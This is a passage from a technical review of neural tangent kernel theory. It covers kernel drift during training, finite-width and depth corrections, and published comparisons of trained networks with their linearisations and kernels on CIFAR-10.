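The kernel rotated rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then kept rotating at a slow, steady rate. A run at a constant learning rate gave the same pattern, so the usual cuts in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown. Fort and colleagues also copied networks partway through training and continued training the copies on differently ordered minibatches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same low-loss region, where a straight line between their weights crossed no barrier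 of higher error. Earlier copies ended up in separate regions.

Fort and colleagues then trained ResNet20 normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point, and trained the linearised network for 200 more epochs. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. Networks linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, depending on the dataset, matched the error of a network trained normally for 200 epochs. These figures somewhat overstate how well the linearised networks performed, because each one was stopped at its lowest test error. They also compare error rates, not individual predictions.

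Fort and colleagues also separated the effect of linearisation from that of the learning rate. They had trained the linearised networks at a rate of 0.001 and the full network at 0.1, so they continued the full network at 0.001 from each epoch. It beat the linearised version only if the switch came within the first few epochs. This suggests that the initial kernel fails early in training even when the steps are small, and that later most of the remaining gap comes from the large steps of ordinary training. In the WideResNet, putting the weights found by linearised training back into the real network brought no improvement. This test takes little compute and can be used on any linearised solution to show whether the weights have left the region where the Taylor expansion holds.

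### What later measurements add

*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) repeats the kernel measurements with VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. After the early phase, the kernel keeps changing but stays within a narrow cone of directions. This later change still matters, because networks perform better the later they switch to linearised training. LeNet, a small convolutional network, did not show the two phases on handwritten digits.

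The learning rate affects the final kernel. Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. Among runs that started from the same weights and reached roughly the same final loss, those with larger learning rates ended with higher kernel-target alignment. They traced this to the edge of stability, where the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix) hovers around $2/\eta$ for a learning rate $\eta$. In the transformer, the alignment rose by 0.005 to 0.010 in each of three periods of falling sharpness and fell by 0.002 to 0.004 in each period of rising sharpness. Kernel drift measured at a small learning rate is therefore not reliable evidence of the drift at a large one.

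Outside image classification, *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) tracks 100 small networks as they learn parton distribution functions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Early on, the kernel changed by up to 6 per cent from one step to the next, and it settled after about 20,000 epochs. By then, several of its smaller leading eigenvalues had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. The paper calls the later phase lazy, but its measure compares neighbouring steps, not the start with the end, so it can miss a large cumulative change. For example, a change of 0.01 per cent per step in a constant direction multiplies a kernel by more than seven over 20,000 steps.

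*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that the kernel of a vision transformer settled within 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run. The measurement used ten training inputs, which give 55 distinct kernel entries. Because the kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs, the result supports at most a fixed-kernel description of the later epochs.

Whether the kernel stays fixed also depends on the loss function. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports that the kernel of an increasingly wide network stays fixed throughout training in regression but diverges in classification. For a classifier, a test at an early checkpoint therefore cannot replace one at the actual stopping time.

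### Choosing a tolerance

The right threshold for drift or cosine distance depends on the purpose of the analysis, but the held-out comparison often gives one directly. Suppose the linearised network has a root-mean-square test error of 0.30, and the root-mean-square difference between its test outputs and the real network's is 0.03. By the triangle inequality, the real network's error lies between 0.27 and 0.33. If the analysis needs a narrower range, the approximation is not good enough.

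| Claim about the real network | What to compare | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Its root-mean-square test error | Held-out outputs | Gap below the error one can accept |
| Its test accuracy | Predicted labels | Fraction of disagreements below the error one can accept |
| It beats another network | Held-out outputs of both networks and their linearisations | The two gaps add up to less than the predicted difference |
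| When it reaches a given loss | Losses of both networks over time | Difference in timing below the error one can accept |
| Which components it learns first | Residual along each initial eigenvector over time | Same order in both networks |
| Its average behaviour over seeds | Outputs averaged over seeds | Gap between the averages below the error one can accept |

A guarantee for all training residuals is harder to get because even a 1 per cent drift can easily exceed the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

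### What to report

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a finite network's kernel depends on the chosen inputs, the current weights and the parameterisation, so a drift figure cannot be reproduced without these details. Anyone reporting drift should give the number of probe inputs, how many were training inputs, and whether the classes were balanced. They should state whether the kernel covers one output, the sum of the outputs or all of them, and whether the matrices were centred.

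Matveev and colleagues offer a workable minimum protocol, which uses 256 fixed, class-balanced training images and three seeds, and reports the median with the full range. Adding held-out images would make the protocol sensitive to changes that affect predictions. Agreement between seeds at initialisation cannot replace measurements during training, because in one group of their networks the initial kernel varied little between seeds but rotated substantially as training proceeded.

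Checkpoints should include step zero, several steps from before the loss has fallen noticeably, and the stopping point, spaced roughly logarithmically. Any reported speed of rotation should include the time between checkpoints. When the kernel moves smoothly, the cosine distance between checkpoints grows with the square of that time, so halving the spacing also halves the apparent speed. Fort and colleagues used a spacing of 0.4 epochs.

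## Estimating the error from finite width, depth, data and training time

Measuring kernel drift takes a complete training run, so it helps to estimate beforehand how far a network will depart from the infinite-width limit. Rigorous bounds give a width that is guaranteed to be sufficient but is usually too large to build. Leading-order estimates come from expanding the behaviour of a wide network in powers of $1/N$, where $N$ is the width. They give realistic error sizes but no guarantee, and they fail when the depth, the training set or the training time is large relative to the width.

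### How a proof arrives at a width

Most proofs that wide networks train like kernels argue that the initial kernel is close to its limit, that the weights move little, and that the kernel therefore stays near its starting point. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, checked a version of this argument in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. Its biases stay frozen, and gradient flow trains the other weights on squared loss. The hidden neurons start in identical pairs with output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, which makes the initial output zero. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the $n$ training inputs. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

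$$\|r(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}.$$

The proof first shows that the initial kernel matrix concentrates around its mean. This matrix is an average of $N/2$ independent random matrices, one for each pair of neurons, so the matrix Bernstein inequality bounds its deviation from the mean. With probability $1-\delta$, the initial matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0/2$ once $N$ is of order $n^2\log(n/\delta)/\lambda_0^2$.

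Now suppose that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/4$ during training. The length of the residual then decays at a rate of at least $\lambda_0/4$, so its total over the whole run is at most $4\|y\|/\lambda_0$. For tanh and inputs of length one, a neuron's weights move at a speed of at most $3\sqrt n\,\|r\|/\sqrt N$. No neuron can therefore travel farther than

$$\frac{12\sqrt n\,\|y\|}{\lambda_0\sqrt N}.$$

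Each kernel entry changes by at most 14 times this distance, and the spectral norm of the change in the whole matrix is at most $n$ times the largest change in an entry. Keeping that product below $\lambda_0/4$ requires

$$N>4.5\times10^5\;\frac{n^3\,\|y\|^2}{\lambda_0^4}.$$

The weights move little only if the kernel is stable, and the kernel is stable only if the weights move little. Zhu avoids a circular argument by considering the first time the kernel would leave its permitted range. Until then the residual decays as required, so the weights do not move far enough to take the kernel to the edge of the range. The kernel therefore never leaves it.

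Zhu evaluated the required widths for random inputs on a sphere, targets of order one and $\delta=0.01$:

| Training set | Width for the concentration step | Width for the whole theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 16 inputs in 8 dimensions | $1.8$ to $2.7\times10^8$ | $2.5$ to $5.4\times10^{15}$ |
| 32 inputs in 16 dimensions | $3.9$ to $9.0\times10^8$ | $1.0$ to $5.5\times10^{16}$ |

The smallest eigenvalue causes much of this. Zhu's numerical estimates of $\lambda_0$ lie between about 0.05 and 0.09, and $1/0.05^4$ is 160,000.

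### Why narrower networks may still follow their kernels

These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so showing that narrower networks fail would take an experiment or a different theorem that proves a large error at small width.

The bound is so large because every step assumes the worst case, with all neurons moving at top speed in the directions that change the kernel most and the changes in all $n^2$ entries reinforcing each other. In an actual run, most of these movements partly cancel. Even with a single training input and a target of 1, the inequality above requires more than 800,000 tanh neurons. The theorem does not cover the linear model solved earlier, because its activation is unbounded, but in that model the kernel grew by only 0.5 per cent with 100 neurons.

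Zhu also shows how much the required width depends on the method of proof. The concentration step uses a crude upper bound on the variance of the random matrices. Replacing this bound with a numerical estimate of the variance, and setting the allowed deviation to the $\lambda_0/2$ that the argument needs, lowers the required width for 16 inputs from 33–61 million to 0.55–1.4 million for the same network and data.

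The guarantee is also weak given the widths required. It covers convergence on the training set and allows the kernel matrix to change by up to $\lambda_0/4$. By the earlier bound on the gap between a network and its linearisation, $\Delta\|r(0)\|/\lambda$, this much drift allows a gap of up to half the initial residual. Since the bound on the drift falls as $1/\sqrt N$, certifying a gap of 1 per cent of the initial residual would require 2,500 times the width. These proofs help identify what makes the approximation harder, such as many examples or nearly identical inputs, but their numbers are unsuitable for choosing a width.

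### Fluctuations and shifts at leading order

The kernel of a finite network of width $N$ fluctuates between initialisations by order $1/\sqrt N$. Averages over initialisations differ from their infinite-width values by the smaller order $1/N$. For example, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one training input of length one and the usual factor of 2 for the ReLU, the initial kernel value $K_0$ is an average of $N$ independent terms, each with mean 2 and variance 12. Its standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{12/N}$, or 0.35 at width 100, while its mean is exactly 2 at every width.

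The average prediction still shifts, because it depends nonlinearly on the kernel. If the kernel stays fixed and the initial output has been subtracted, the residual at time $t$ is $-y\,e^{-K_0t}$. Expanding the exponential around $K_0=2$ gives a relative fluctuation of $t\sqrt{12/N}$ in the residual and a relative increase of $6t^2/N$ in its average.

| Width | Fluctuation between networks at $t=1$ | Shift of the average at $t=1$ |
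|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3.5% | 0.06% |

The average residual is larger than in the limit because training more slowly than the limit raises the residual by more than training faster by the same amount lowers it. Kernel drift adds another shift of order $1/N$. In deeper networks, the average initial kernel can also differ from its limit by an amount of order $1/N$.

The fluctuation and the shift both contribute to the expected squared error at order $1/N$. The fluctuation enters as its square, and the shift is multiplied by the infinite network's error, so the shift drops out at this order only where that error is zero.

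*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) derives how these corrections evolve during training. It uses mean-field scaling with an adjustable strength of feature learning, and lazy training is the limit where that strength goes to zero. In that limit, each network's kernel stays fixed at its random initial value. For one training example with kernel value $\lambda$, the spread of the residual across networks is proportional to $t\,e^{-\lambda t}$. It grows until $t=1/\lambda$, then decays to zero as every network reaches the target. On a test input the spread remains, because different kernels extrapolate differently from the same training point.

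With feature learning, errors in the output also alter the kernel, so fluctuations in the output and the kernel affect each other. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. The variance of the kernel rose at first and then fell to a lower value, and stronger feature learning left less variance in the test output. In a deeper, four-layer linear network, however, stronger feature learning raised the peak variance of the training error, but lowered the final variance of the kernel relative to its squared mean. The spread at initialisation is therefore a poor guide to the spread after training when the kernel changes.

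The constants in front of $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/N$ depend on the architecture and the data, so one usually has to measure them. A variance estimated from 20 initialisations has a standard error of about 32 per cent, and 200 initialisations reduce this to 10 per cent. Doubling the width should halve the variance. If it does not, higher powers of $1/N$ matter and the leading-order estimate is unreliable.

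### What averaging an ensemble removes

Averaging the outputs of $E$ independently initialised networks divides their variance by $E$ but leaves the shift unchanged, so even a very large ensemble of narrow networks does not reproduce the infinite-width prediction. In the ReLU example at width 100 and $t=1$, the relative variance is 0.12 and the squared shift is 0.0036. Averaging 33 networks reduces the variance to about the size of the squared shift, and averaging many more brings little improvement.

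Bordelon and Pehlevan found such a shift in 2023 in six-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged eight networks at each width $N$, and the ensembles of narrower networks learned more slowly. At large widths, the speed of learning differed from its infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to $1/N$, and second-order effects appeared at widths of around 100 or less. When the researchers rescaled time to remove the difference in speed, the training losses of the ensembles coincided. Finite width therefore mainly changed the speed of learning, which matters for any prediction about early stopping. These networks used mean-field scaling, so their kernel still changes during training in the infinite-width limit.

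One can also average the kernels before solving the regression. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) compared this with averaging the networks' outputs, using ReLU networks of width 100. In the lazy regime, regression with the average of the trained kernels had a much lower test error than output averaging. With strong feature learning, the difference was negligible. Averaging the kernels reduces their noise before the matrix inversion can turn part of it into a shift, but it requires computing a kernel for every network.

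### Depth relative to width

In a deep network, the random fluctuations of the layers multiply. Take a ReLU network whose weights have variance $2/N$ and whose biases are zero. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the activations by a random factor

$$\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,g_i)^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The factor has mean 1 and variance $5/N$. Gaussian weights treat all directions alike, so the factors of different layers are independent. After $L$ layers the squared length $q$ therefore satisfies

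$$\frac{\mathbb E[q^2]}{\mathbb E[q]^2}=\Big(1+\frac5N\Big)^L\approx e^{5L/N}.$$

The relative standard deviation is 23 per cent for 10 layers of width 1,000 and 79 per cent for 10 layers of width 100. It is also about 79 per cent for 100 layers of width 1,000, because that network has the same ratio of depth to width as 10 layers of width 100.

The squared length of the last activations is one part of the NTK, and the other parts contain similar products. In 2019, Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved that, with this initialisation, the corresponding ratio for the NTK, $\mathbb E[K^2]/\mathbb E[K]^2$, is also exponential in $L/N$. They found the same dependence for the change in the kernel during one gradient step. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes.

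Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020, *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*) found in experiments with fully connected ReLU and tanh networks that other initialisations behave differently. Let the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and let $\chi$ be the factor by which the squared gradient changes, on average, as it passes back through a layer. For the ReLU, $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$. Gradients vanish with depth if $\chi<1$ (the ordered phase) and explode if $\chi>1$ (the chaotic phase). The initialisation that Hanin and Nica studied has $\chi=1$, the border between the two phases.

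Seleznova and Kutyniok estimated the randomness of the kernel from 200 initialisations per setting:

- In the ordered phase, the kernel was nearly deterministic at every depth, and training changed it little.
- On the border, its standard deviation was a noticeable fraction of its mean in deep networks.
- In the chaotic phase, $\mathbb E[K^2]/\mathbb E[K]^2$ grew exponentially with $L/N$, and training changed the kernel more in deeper networks.

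Deep networks in the ordered phase are hard to train, even though the phase seems ideal for a kernel analysis. At $\sigma_w^2=1.5$, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per layer, which leaves less than 0.02 per cent of it after 30 layers. The phase matters less in shallow networks, whose kernels varied little at any of the tested weight variances. A successful kernel prediction for a three-layer network is therefore not enough reason to trust one for a thirty-layer network.

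### Does infinite width or depth make the kernel trivial?

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the standard conclusions that hidden features stay fixed as width grows to infinity and that very deep kernels are useless for prediction.

To study the effect of width, they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text. Training moved the last hidden layer's activation vector a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any single neuron was only about 0.1. They also argue that, with probability one, training changes the inner product of two inputs' activations in this layer.

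This is compatible with a fixed kernel. If each of $N$ neurons changes by about $1/\sqrt N$, the total change has length of order one at every width. The inner product of the activations has $N$ terms, so it can also change by order one while its relative change falls as $1/N$. The kernel depends on the inner product divided by $N$, which becomes constant. St-Arnaud and colleagues keep the last hidden layer finite in their interpretation, whereas the standard theorem makes it infinitely wide. In their experiment, the largest single-neuron change grew from 0.096 to 0.138 between the two widths. It should shrink under the fixed-kernel scaling, so these runs do not establish what happens in the limit. Their result is a reason to define "feature learning" carefully, but it does not undermine kernel regression for wide networks.

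The argument about depth concerns a network that is infinitely wide before it becomes deep. As its depth $L$ grows, the ReLU kernel between any two different inputs of length one tends to a quarter of its value for identical inputs. All test inputs then look equally similar to every training example. Kernel regression with this limiting kernel predicts the same value everywhere outside the training set,

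$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+3},$$

which is almost the mean of the targets.

St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the collapse happens at greater depth for inputs that are close together. Two inputs at a small angle $\theta$ become indistinguishable from an unrelated pair only when the depth $L$ is much larger than about $1/\theta$. In a larger training set, a test input is likely to have closer neighbours, so a deeper kernel can still separate them from unrelated inputs. A larger training set also has smaller kernel eigenvalues, so St-Arnaud and colleagues stop training before a time of order $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. With depth and stopping time chosen this way, the predictor need not collapse to a constant.

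Their bound on the size of the predictor still grows in proportion to $n$, so it does not guarantee a low test error. It also assumes that the ratio of depth to width is essentially zero and does not account for the randomness that Hanin and Nica found.

### More data can expose the width

A larger training set improves the infinite-width predictor, but a finite network keeps an error from its random initialisation, and this error dominates beyond some number of examples. Atanasov and colleagues studied this in 2022 with three-layer ReLU networks that learned polynomials of inputs on a sphere. At width 1,000, they trained 400 networks for each setting, combining 20 random training sets with 20 initialisations. They defined the critical size $n^*$ as the number of examples at which variance between initialisations accounts for half the test error.

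For these polynomials, $n^*$ grew roughly as $\sqrt N$. The infinite-width kernel's error falls as $1/n^2$, while the variance of the finite network's kernel is of order $1/N$, so the two are comparable when $n$ is about $\sqrt N$. At width 1,000 this is only about 32 examples, up to a constant. The square root is specific to this task. If the infinite-width error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the same comparison gives

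$$n^*\sim N^{1/\beta}.$$

At width 1,000, again up to a constant, this is 1,000 examples for $\beta=1$ and a million for $\beta=0.5$. A finite network therefore departs from its limit with fewer examples on an easy task, where the error falls quickly.

Lazy networks did worse than the infinite-width kernel throughout, and the gap widened with more data. Networks with a small output scale, and so stronger feature learning, had a larger $n^*$ and beat the kernel over an intermediate range of training-set sizes, but with enough data they also did worse than the kernel. Averaging 20 networks removed much of the excess error, which confirms that most of that error came from initialisation. Atanasov and colleagues saw similar benefits from feature learning and ensembling in wide ResNets on CIFAR.

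The fluctuation can also grow with the number of training examples. For two-layer linear networks with uncorrelated training inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance of the training error is of order $n/N$, because every example adds a direction in which the outputs can fluctuate. Their $1/N$ expansion broke down once $n$ was comparable to $N$. A width that is adequate for a pilot study on 1,000 examples may therefore be too small for the full dataset.

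### Long runs and large learning rates

Small errors in the kernel accumulate over time. In the ReLU example above, the relative fluctuation of the residual at width 10,000 is 3.5 per cent at $t=1$ and 17 per cent at $t=5$. The residual is tiny by $t=5$, so the absolute error may not matter for a test prediction, but the predicted time to reach a very low loss can be wrong.

Longer training also moves the weights farther. In the linearised network, removing a residual component of size $|r_k|$ with kernel eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ takes a weight movement of $|r_k|/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. A component 1 per cent as large as the main one, with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller, therefore takes just as much movement to remove. The last part of training, which often fits noise in the labels, can add as much error to the linear approximation as all the training before it.

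A large learning rate can change the kernel within a few steps. In the two-layer linear model, with one training input of 1, a target of 0 and learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$f_{s+1}=f_s\Big(1-\eta K_s+\frac{\eta^2f_s^2}{N}\Big),\qquad K_{s+1}=K_s-\frac{\eta f_s^2}{N}\,(4-\eta K_s).$$

With a fixed kernel, the output diverges if $\eta K>2$. In the real network, the $1/N$ terms become significant as the output grows, and as long as $\eta K<4$, they shrink the kernel until it is small enough for the output to converge. For example, with $N=100$, $\eta=1.5$ and starting values $f=1$ and $K=2$, the output swings to about $-5.9$ after three steps and then shrinks towards zero, while the kernel falls from 2 to 0.15.

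Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described this as the catapult effect in 2020. Widening the network does not prevent it. In a wider network, the output must grow larger, to order $\sqrt N$, before the kernel changes appreciably, but because the growth is exponential, this takes only about $\log N$ steps. A kernel analysis is therefore unreliable for a network trained with a learning rate above $2/\lambda_{\max}$, even if the final loss looks normal.

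An infinite-width description can remain accurate when training takes large steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the mean-field limit with networks of width 500 on one training example. With strong feature learning, the kernel rose to $2/\eta$ and then oscillated around it, so the fixed-kernel assumption failed. The infinite-width equations still followed the kernel closely, and the predicted variance between networks decreased after the kernel reached $2/\eta$.

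### Weight decay and grokking

Without weight decay, a network trained on squared loss stops changing once it has fitted its targets. Weight decay adds a penalty $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) uses this continued movement of the weights to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but starts to generalise only much later.

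Their theory covers networks in which multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$, such as ReLU networks without biases. For these, the product of the parameter gradients and the current weights is $D$ times the output. Adding the pull of weight decay to the residual equation therefore gives

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-(K+D\omega I)\,r-D\omega\,y.$$

With a fixed kernel, this has the same effect as a ridge of $D\omega$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the residual settles at

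$$r_j=-\frac{D\omega}{\lambda_j+D\omega}\,y_j.$$

With $D=2$ and $\omega=0.01$, the error is 2 per cent of the target for a component with eigenvalue 1, and 67 per cent for one with eigenvalue 0.01. The network can classify every training example correctly and still have large errors in components with small kernel eigenvalues.

These errors go on changing the kernel. For one hidden layer, Pracher and colleagues follow the kernel's strength $\Lambda$ along a single target direction, with target component $y$. Once the residual has settled, they obtain

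$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\omega\left(\frac{c\,y}{\Lambda+2\omega}-\Lambda\right),$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the residual changes the kernel. The first term strengthens the direction and the second weakens it. Both are slow when $\omega$ is small, so the change takes a time of order $1/\omega$, or $1/(\eta\omega)$ gradient steps. Held-out accuracy can rise sharply at the end of this period, when many test examples cross their decision boundaries at about the same time.

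Increasing the width does not stop this motion. In the two-layer linear model, $c=4y/N$, and for small $\omega$ the kernel moves from 2 towards $2|y|/\sqrt N$. For a target of 1, the end point is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000, so the wider network ends farther from its initial kernel. The standard infinite-width theorems do not include weight decay, so they do not rule this out.

Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo a prime number. In a ReLU network trained on half of all pairs modulo 97, periodic patterns matching the task kept strengthening in the kernel between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was flat for much of that time. They then trained networks on addition modulo 23 over an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy reached 10 per cent was proportional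 to $1/(\eta\omega)$. A small transformer, which does not satisfy the homogeneity condition, showed the same scaling at an 80 per cent threshold.

Ridge regression with fixed features can also grok on this timescale, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, so the timing alone is not evidence that the kernel changed. The measured change in the kernel is better evidence, but it comes from one network. The equation for $\Lambda$ also ignores interactions between directions and assumes that $c$ is positive and roughly constant. Strong weight decay can prevent generalisation, or even the initial fit.

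An analysis that treats the kernel as fixed is limited to roughly $1/(\eta\omega)$ training steps. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and weight decay $\omega$ of 0.0005, which are common settings for image classifiers, the limit is 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The analysis should cover far fewer steps than this, or use a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, which in the linearised network gives kernel ridge regression with the initial kernel.

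## Checking against past comparisons of networks and their kernels

Since 2019, researchers have compared trained networks with their linearisations and kernels, mostly on CIFAR-10. Their results give a rough idea of the gap to expect for a similar network before one runs a linearised control. Most of these studies report only accuracy, so a small gap is not enough to establish a match, though a large one rules it out.

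### How closely wide networks follow their linearisations

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reported excellent agreement between the predictions of networks of practical size and those of their linearised versions, across several architectures, optimisers and losses. Arora and colleagues replied that the agreement held for the first few iterations, and that linearisation could lower accuracy by 5 percentage points even on two classes of CIFAR-10. But that figure is the difference in accuracy between the initial kernels of their 128-channel networks and the limiting kernel, so it does not show that a network departs from its own linearisation.

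A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained ReLU networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. The fully connected network had three layers of width 2,048. The convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, and either flattened the last feature map or applied global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. In the base case, they trained each network without weight decay, at a learning rate below the linearised network's stability limit, until it had fitted almost all its training images. A finite network should match its kernel under these conditions. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the NTK parameterisation.

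| Network | Real network | Linearised network | Limiting NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one network | 46 | 49 | 58 |
| Fully connected, initial function subtracted | 52 | 52 | 58 |
| Fully connected, average of 64 networks | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Convolutional without pooling, one network | 61 | 56 | 67 |
| Convolutional without pooling, initial function subtracted | 58 | 59 | 67 |
| Convolutional without pooling, average of 64 networks | 71 | 65 | 67 |
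| Convolutional with pooling, one network | 81 | about 70 | 77 |
| Convolutional with pooling, average of 64 networks | 85 | not available | 77 |

For the fully connected network, averaging the outputs of many networks brings the real and linearised networks to the same accuracy as the kernel. For the convolutional network without pooling, the averaged real networks are still 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than both the kernel and the averaged linearised networks. Averaging 64 networks removes nearly all the variance between seeds, so most of this difference must come from a shift in the average prediction. In the standard parameterisation, the same ensemble reaches only about 67 per cent accuracy, the same as the kernel.

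The linearised network with pooling did badly for a different reason, which is that it trained too slowly. After more than 10 million steps it still classified fewer than 90 per cent of its training images correctly. Pooling makes the kernel matrix worse conditioned by a factor equal to the number of pixels, which is 1,024 here. A linearised control may therefore score poorly only because its training is unfinished, so reports should give its training accuracy alongside its test accuracy. Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids slow training but is still subject to rounding error. Lee and colleagues found that single precision fails for pooling kernels at around 10,000 images.

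### Accuracy of convolutional networks and their kernels

Arora and colleagues made the first full-scale comparison on CIFAR-10 in 2019, with networks of 1,024 channels. They used squared loss and an output multiplier of 0.05, and left out batch normalisation, data augmentation and weight decay. Test accuracies are percentages, and layer counts include the final fully connected layer.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
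|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernel correctly predicts that pooling helps at every depth, but it does not predict the effect of depth. Without pooling, the network's accuracy rises by almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while the kernel's accuracy peaks at 6 layers and is slightly lower at 21 layers than at 3. Arora and colleagues suggested choosing architectures by the accuracy of their kernels on a small training set, because kernels fitted to 2,000 images ranked the architectures much as the full comparison did. Most of that agreement comes from pooling. Among the networks without pooling, the kernels fitted to 2,000 images rank the 21-layer network below the 6-layer one, although the 21-layer network is 11 points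 more accurate.

The gaps also depend on choices that have little to do with width. Arora and colleagues reported the best of three learning rates, 0.1, 1 and 10, so some of their networks may have trained at too high a rate for the kernel description to hold. Lee and colleagues kept the rate low and found a gap of 3 to 4 points with pooling, compared with the earlier 5 to 7. They then partially whitened the images, which makes the variances of different input directions more equal. This raised the pooling kernel's accuracy from 77 to 83 per cent and left it 1 to 2 points behind the network.

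For fully connected networks, the kernel's lead depends on how the network is trained. The lead is 10 to 12 points over a single network trained with squared loss and a small learning rate. Cross-entropy loss raises the network's accuracy from 46–48 to 53–55 per cent, and tuned weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping bring it to 58–59, level with the kernel. With squared loss, the same tuning, and random crops and flips, the network reaches 67–69 per cent, while the best kernels with augmentation reach about 62. The augmentation is not equivalent in the two cases, because Lee and colleagues had to fit the kernel to separate augmented copies of the dataset and average the predictions. Kernels therefore outperform fully connected networks in the base case, but not when the networks are trained as people usually train them.

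In the same experiments, with a carefully tuned ridge, the NNGP kernel was usually at least as accurate as the NTK, even though the NTK accounts for training in every layer and the NNGP kernel only for training in the last. On plain CIFAR-10 images the difference was small. The NNGP kernel scored 58.6 per cent against the NTK's 58.3 for the fully connected architecture, and 78 against 77 with pooling, with no clear difference without pooling. With augmentation the difference grew to between 1 and 3 points. Lee and colleagues saw the same trend on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, but less consistently on small tables of regression data. The NNGP kernel also needs about half the memory and computation, so it is a sensible first choice for someone who only wants an accurate kernel.

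### Why a better kernel is also a mismatch

A kernel that is more accurate than its network predicts that network imperfectly, even though the higher accuracy can look like a success for the theory. If the network gets 46 per cent of the test images right and the kernel gets 58, they must label at least 12 per cent of the images differently, so someone using the kernel to predict the network's labels would be wrong at least that often.

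For fully connected networks, the mismatch comes mainly from the part of its random initial function that each network keeps after training. In the standard parameterisation, Lee and colleagues measured a mean squared test error of 0.044 for single networks, 0.030 for an ensemble averaging 64 networks and 0.031 for the kernel. About a third of a single network's error was therefore variance between seeds. The kernel would have underestimated that network's error by about 30 per cent, but it is still a good guide to the ensemble's accuracy.

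A kernel can also outperform a network because the network was not fully trained. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the three-layer network without pooling did not reach full training accuracy within 3,000 epochs at any of the learning rates tried, while kernel regression fits every training target exactly.

Feature learning often raises a network's accuracy and variance between seeds lowers it, so the two effects can cancel. This may happen somewhere between 6 and 11 layers, where the network without pooling becomes more accurate than its kernel.

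### Weight decay and large learning rates

Lee and colleagues then changed the base case one choice at a time. They tried learning rates up to 32 times the estimated stability limit of the linearised network. The best rates above the limit improved the fully connected and pooling networks by 1 to 2 points. For the convolutional network without pooling, the gain was 5 points in the standard parameterisation and close to zero in the NTK parameterisation.

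Weight decay alone added 1 to 2 points on average. Weight decay with early stopping raised the convolutional network without pooling from 61 to 76 per cent in the NTK parameterisation and from 57 to 67 per cent in the standard one. The kernel reaches 67 per cent in both, so these two common settings took the network from 6 points behind the kernel to 9 points ahead in the NTK parameterisation, but only drew it level in the standard one. Penalising the distance from the initial weights instead, which is kernel ridge regression for a linearised network, brought no improvement. The benefit therefore seems to come from the part of weight decay that a fixed kernel leaves out.

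In a convolutional layer, shifting the image shifts the activations, because all positions share the same filters. Without pooling, this sharing has no effect on the outputs in the infinite-width limit, so the kernel cannot represent it. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues shifted or cropped the test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. The kernel would therefore have described the wide network's robustness to shifts reasonably well, but the narrow network's badly.

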